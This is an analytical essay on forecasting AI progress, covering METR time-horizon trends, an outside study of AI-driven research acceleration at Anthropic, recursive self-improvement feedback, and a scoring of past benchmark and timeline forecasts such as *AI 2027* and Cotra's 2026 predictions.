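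Later models have gone well past the simple S-curve. Its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point in June 2025, when the curve had to pass between o3, at 94 minutes, and GPT-5, so the ceiling is roughly three to five hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which the fit left out, was already 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper with an estimated 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5 hours, is about at the ceiling. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

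The product model stayed plausible for longer, because it agrees with METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. The early evidence since then is against it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR's original exponential, which starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 207 days, reaches only eight and a half hours by that date. METR had changed its tasks, so the exact ratio means little, but the exponential was too low, which is the opposite of the error the researchers warned about.

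### Why a limit does not give a date

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander grants that no process can grow forever, but argues that a curve need not flatten at the moment somebody analyses it. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters expected year after year that the growth of solar power would stop, and it didn't. Alexander gives the Pennsylvania paper first place in this "hall of fame" of mistaken forecasts, because the next model released was far above the paper's curve.

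Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow. Several technologies in turn pushed the airspeed record up until each reached its limit, and an engineer could have worked out that the last of them, the ramjet, tops out at around 3,500 km/h. Nobody understands AI that well. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods or why scaling laws work.

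He suggests using Lindy's law for a process that is a complete mystery. Under this rule, something will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives about seven more years. In the usual mathematical form of the law, a trend that has lasted *T* years ends within the next *s* years with probability *s* ÷ (*T* + *s*). A trend that has lasted seven years therefore has a 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two.

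The answer depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander also describes the law as counting from the last change in the trend, and the pace of AI progress changed in 2024. Counting from September of that year makes the trend a little over two years old, and its chance of ending within two more years rises to almost half. The law also doesn't predict whether a trend will end by slowing down or by speeding up. Alexander's argument works well against anyone who expects a plateau now because progress must eventually reach a limit, but it only weakly supports any particular number of further years.

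### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures of capability to see whether the pace of progress had changed. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, and one fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models and to all other models.

A curve with more parameters can always fit old data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, compared its forecast with the models that followed, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI then dropped models one at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. This is a harder test than the Pennsylvania researchers used, and it resembles what a forecaster has to do.

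The separate lines did best on every measure except the coding benchmark WeirdML, the only one without a speed-up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI corrected for more frequent model releases, which can look like faster progress. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

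The match in timing doesn't isolate a cause, because over the same few months developers began using much more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them compute for longer on each answer. Epoch AI uses the label "reasoning models" for all three.

If reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, some of it should be temporary. Post-training started at about a hundredth of pre-training's compute, so it could grow quickly without adding much to total compute. If it grew tenfold a year while pre-training stayed constant, it would catch up after two years, in about autumn 2026, and could then grow only as fast as the total budget. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* finds that horizons have been doubling about every 3.5 months and describes a scenario in which they return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

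No such slowdown had appeared by November, when METR's updated doubling time was 3.6 months. That counts against a sharp end to the gains on that date, but less clearly against the argument itself. The date depends on how fast companies expanded reinforcement learning, which few of them disclose, and other gains may have hidden the slowdown. In Epoch AI's latest data, Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above the index's trend line, and the evidence for a second speed-up is strongest at Anthropic.

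### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and saw scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staffing data. The Indian Express reports that the newest models METR examined had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

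METR found that progress on Anthropic's version of the capability index sped up 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in the year from October 2025 the company made about as much progress as two years at the old pace would have brought. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could instead see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

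METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR also considered a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The timing better fits AI as the cause, because the trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

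METR's best guess, according to Infobae, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

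Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and does not yet make major contributions alone. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

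Kwa (2026), in a July note for METR, tried to estimate the effect of coding agents on individual researchers without asking them. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that the agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. In a simple version of such a calculation, if code accounts for a third of what determines output, eight times as much code only doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. The assumption about the code is doubtful because agents may write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

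The largest problem is that outsiders can check very little of the study. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

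The uncertainty also affects when Anthropic must act on a safety commitment. According to Rodriguez, the company had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR estimated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, with an interval too wide to show which side of two the company was on. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market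 filing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had set out several rival explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's scores first jumped. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. It may also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which brings future progress forward without making it faster. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Todd also considered whether models were learning general skills that would make long tasks easier and easier. He doubted at the time that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

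Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord makes a similar point about size. Ord allows for a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Mythos and finds that the remaining scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach users in large steps. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a model trained with five times as much compute delivers a normal year's increase at once, and a line fitted to a short period around its release will be too steep.

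Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It also reran the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure near two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Ord's estimate is within METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, so he is mainly disputing the central figure. On his estimate, if AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would be adding about a third to the old pace instead of almost three-quarters.

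Other inputs could also explain some of what METR attributes to AI. METR lists the risk that it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, and it arrived at the 80% partly by ruling out other explanations, which fails if it overlooked one. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against rival companies' models than against its own past, which also suggests other causes. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests.

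Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration in the index may be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that progress on WeirdML, the measure furthest from what developers train for, did not speed up in 2024. But the index can also miss progress. According to METR, improvement in mathematics test scores had not sped up much even as AI systems were helping to solve famous open problems.

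### When feedback sustains itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. A speed-up from AI doesn't by itself show that the process will keep accelerating. METR's central question about this process is whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models this question.

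The equation for algorithmic efficiency that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used to study a compute slowdown shows what this depends on. In that model, each doubling of research input eventually buys λ ÷ β doublings of efficiency. Call this ratio *r*. Now suppose that better AI also counts as more research input, so that every doubling of efficiency doubles the input too. An outside doubling of research input buys *r* doublings of efficiency, which supply *r* more doublings of input, which buy *r*² more doublings of efficiency, and so on. The total is

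*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1.

If *r* is 0.5, the feedback adds up to one doubling of efficiency, and if *r* is 0.8, it adds up to four. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and progress continues without further outside help. Progress also accelerates if *r* is above 1.

The need for experiments weakens the feedback loop, because AI systems that write code faster do not produce more chips to test it on. If AI can multiply only half of the research input, on a logarithmic scale, then each round of feedback has half the effect and *r* would have to exceed 2. METR saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it said that its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic removed the analysis of them.

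METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with *r* above or below 1, since a large one-time gain from better tools can double the pace even if the loop is weak. Rodriguez describes a future in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, which requires *r* to stay above 1. Several people moved their forecasts towards that future after the report. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. These are informed judgements, but the 1.9 estimate can't establish them.

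Another popular trend line has the same weakness. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. If "almost none" means 1% and the interval is half a year, a straight line through the two points reaches 97% early in 2028. An S-curve through the same points reaches 92% early in 2027, because it assumes the odds will rise another 33-fold in the next six months. In Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, Claude leads research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

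### What the next year could show

A forecaster can write down what each possibility implies for late 2027. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and uses the index's growth before and after reasoning models, with a further doubling of pace as the third case:

| What happens | Points gained on the index in a year | Time horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to its earlier pace | 6 | 130 hours (doubling every 7 months) |
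| The present line continues | 14 | 400 hours (doubling every 3.6 months) |
| The pace doubles | 28 | 4,000 hours (doubling every 1.8 months) |

A doubled pace would be fairly easy to distinguish from the present one on the index. A slowdown would be harder to detect, because the 8-point difference is smaller than the 10-point range Epoch AI gives for a single forecast. Several record-setting models would have to fall below the line to show a slowdown.

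If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, growth would still be exponential. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth would be a doubling time that kept shrinking over at least two successive periods and at more than one company. Mild acceleration of this kind would be undetectable for a year. If each doubling of the horizon took 5% less time than the last, the table's 400 hours would become 470, a difference well within METR's error. On an S-curve, each doubling would take longer than the last.

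Timing could also help separate the causes. If Anthropic's gains came from catching up, its pace should fall back towards its rivals' now that it leads the index. If they came from one larger model, its scores should rise slowly until the next big increase in size. If feedback from AI research caused them, the acceleration should continue while compute grows at its usual rate, and should appear at other companies once their models are as useful to researchers. When the gains from expanding reinforcement learning end, every company that relied on them should slow down. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which could help if it includes scores over time.

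Saturated tests or a deliberate slowdown could produce a false bend. Scores level off as models approach a test's maximum, so a plateau is meaningful only on tests that the best models still mostly fail. Companies may also slow development on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they follow through, the line could flatten without any technical limit, and it could steepen again when the slowdown ends.

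## How past forecasts turned out

Several well-known forecasts for 2022 to 2026 can now be scored, but Sarma and colleagues name the shortage of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of the field. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecasts that have resolved are hard to sort into those based on trend lines and those based on expert opinion, because most of the forecasters used both.

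### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. The forecasters used past rates of progress, expert opinion and their own judgement. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared their predictions for June 2022 with the actual scores.

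| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too early. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of their distributions, so the forecasters had also been too confident.

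The forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from on MATH, where the record was 6.9%. It was still about 7% until Google announced a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, but the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no record of their predictions to check this.

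Forecasts were better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, based partly on overall trends and partly on a list of likely improvements, such as larger models. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again.

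### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records on other subjects, to predict 2024 scores on the same two benchmarks. Participants relied on judgement and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, which models passed a year before the forecast date. The superforecasters had not taken Google's result into account.

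Both groups then revised their forecasts. Steinhardt could not score the new ones in 2023, so he compared them with Metaculus forecasts, which had another year of data. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% and 30%. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The experts may have done better only because they heard about Google's result in time.

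A later panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Models had nearly reached that figure by May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of about four hours. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### The 2025 survey

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with what happened. The last column below divides the actual rise by the forecast rise, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means the quantity rose twice as much as forecast.

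| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
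| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The starting scores make the FrontierMath forecasts look better than they were. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference figures a few weeks after the survey opened, so some people had a much smaller rise to predict. The other benchmark forecasts were still good by the standard of 2022, and four of the five missed by 13 points or less, counting RE-Bench's 0.03 as 3 points.

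On Cybench, several respondents ignored the existing trend and argued that the tasks looked hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise rapidly to the benchmark's ceiling because companies were training specifically for it. The benchmark's faulty tests may be part of the reason they were wrong.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. All three rose. Many respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise in making CBRN weapons.

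People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on one-year benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later. A good record on these forecasts is therefore little evidence for anyone's longer-term views.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It combines extrapolated trends in compute and time horizons with a good deal of judgement about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. Its predictions for 2025 were specific enough to check, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded these predictions from their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

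| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The authors estimated that progress across all the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% after more data came in. The estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors think the category averages are the better guide.

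In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. At 75% of its pace, without that allowance, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

The time-horizon prediction is harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. In tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter read the published curve as predicting four hours by the end of 2025 and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes that November, about a ninth of the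 predicted length. But horizons were growing so fast that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring, only a few months later than the curve predicted.

The qualitative predictions held up better. The scenario described agents in 2025 that were impressive in selected examples, unreliable in practice and slow to gain ordinary users, while coding agents began to change how programmers worked. The authors judged most of this to be on pace, but doubted that people had given agents as much work through Slack or Teams as predicted.

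Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimated progress on real work. He finds that its 80% horizon is more than 100 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal data imply. The doubts about his similar comparison for METR's chart apply here too. He also says these forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

### How the authors changed their minds

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his dates later after publishing the scenario, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had made their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They had begun to doubt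 their reliance on time horizons, partly because no one knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to a fully automated programmer.

The November update was much larger, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now think AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

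A forecast can be behind on most of its measures and ahead on one. The 75% grade covers many quantities, including valuations and benchmark scores, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. In February the authors had graded that speedup as behind pace.

Other forecasters had also been too cautious. According to thezvi, the METR team did not expect substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both forecasts rested on judgement. But the outcome is also an uncertain estimate, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some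 people are overreacting. A model that missed this year's speed-up is an unreliable basis for predicting when the next one will come, even without the runs that did not match METR's estimate.

### Cotra's 2026 forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast in 2020, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January that year. She explains her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the pace since 2019, it would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

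Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That is 1.7 times her January median and equal to her 80th percentile, with nearly four months of the year left. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the longest would be about 85 hours at the end of December, much closer to her revised figure. METR changed its tasks during the year, so neither forecast can be scored exactly.

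Cotra also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, which at the current rate of progress is about four months ahead of her forecast. She had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during the year. That had not happened by November, but one outcome is not enough to tell whether 10% was too high.

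### Are errors slow on benchmarks and fast in the world?

Many people believe that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. Sorting the forecasts by the direction of their errors gives only partial support:

| | Outcome came faster or higher | Close | Outcome came slower or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and time horizons | MATH, MMLU and video recognition in 2022; Cybench; OSWorld; the institute's 80% horizon; Cotra's horizon and index score | RE-Bench; FrontierMath; MATH in 2023 | Adversarial CIFAR-10; SWE-bench Verified, in both the survey and *AI 2027*; *AI 2027*'s published horizon curve |
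| Effects in the world | AI companies' revenue in the survey; OpenAI's biological risk level; AI's speed-up of AI research in 2026 | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* | Public concern; the $500 billion valuation; weakly general AI on Metaculus; self-driving cars |

Of the twelve forecasts of test scores, eight were too low and four were too high. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, and their errors were independent, at least eight of twelve would be too low about 19% of the time. These errors are not fully independent, so the split is weak evidence that forecasts tend to be too low. The sizes of the errors are better evidence. The forecast for MATH in 2022 was too low by 38 points and the one for Cybench by 20, while the two SWE-bench forecasts were too high by 7 and 10.5 points.

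The forecasts in the second row don't consistently err in one direction. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025 from Epoch AI's corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, while the respondents who explained their forecasts often assumed it would double or triple. Cotra reviewed her own 2025 predictions and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Epoch AI points out that the survey's forecasters were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. They still underestimated revenue by half.

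The forecasts that were too early mostly concern outcomes that depend on many people or institutions, such as public opinion, investors and traffic regulators. Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars were years too early, and the optimist lost the 2010 bet on the same technology. Revenue can grow as soon as enough customers find a product worth paying for. This difference is a plausible explanation for the errors, but a handful of cases cannot establish it.

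Metaculus is the least clear case, because its question about weakly general AI, which requires one system to pass a fixed list of tests, is still open, so no outcome yet shows whether its forecasters were wrong. In July 2026 they put the date at August 2028, later than they had in 2025, although benchmark scores had kept rising. Over a longer period, however, Metaculus estimates for artificial general intelligence shrank from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues.

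### Trend lines against expert judgement

Cotra's forecast allows a rough comparison, because others can extend the same series without using any judgement beyond choosing a starting year. From Claude Opus 4.5's first estimate of 4.8 hours in November 2025, METR's various doubling times give these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Models included | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
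| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 19 hours |
| 165 days | since 2023, METR's older tasks | 26 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023, METR's newer tasks | 40 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024, METR's newer tasks | 110 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour result in September had already passed the first two forecasts and matched the third. METR published the last two doubling times two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so she could not have used them. Her January median was a little better than the long trend and her revision resembles the fastest trend, so much of her judgement went into deciding which trend to believe.

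Elsewhere, trend lines have a mixed record. On Cybench, forecasters who argued against the trend did worse than the trend would have, according to the survey's own analysis. Extending a plausible growth rate underestimated revenue. On MATH in 2021, a line through scores near zero would have missed the jump, just as the forecasters did. One commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking instead at how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose after release. The record on one of these, LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

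Expert surveys about distant dates look like the weakest forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all labour moved 48 years earlier. Such large revisions suggest that the earlier dates had little basis, although a year of news can change the outlook. Forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead did better, at least in 2023 and 2025, but they came from different people answering easier questions. Extending the recent trend and widening the range to allow for jumps would have matched or beaten most of the judgement-based forecasts here, but the record includes no case where forecasters used both methods to answer the same questions in advance.

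### Famous forecasts are a biased sample

People remember the MATH forecast because it was badly wrong and *AI 2027* because it was alarming. The 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 are a less selective sample. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had been clearly resolved by June 2023. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, which Prieto cites, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, whereas most people conclude from MATH that forecasters underestimate it. But 42 of the 111 questions had no clear answer yet, and forecasts on those with long deadlines or vague wording may have different errors from the rest.

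The forecasts also overlap in time. The survey and *AI 2027* both mispredicted 2025 results on SWE-bench Verified, so these errors should count as one surprise. Reasoning models arrived just before both forecasts and affected nearly every benchmark at once. The record since 2021 therefore covers perhaps three distinct episodes: the jump in 2022, the spread of reasoning models through 2025, and the acceleration of 2026.

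Some of the same people were also involved in several of these forecasts and in evaluating them. Eli Lifland predicted MATH scores in 2021, co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped grade it, and commented on the survey's write-up. Cotra placed third among the survey's 421 participants and now works at METR, whose measurements are used to judge her horizon forecast. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about extreme risks from AI as a small world. They may share evidence and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.
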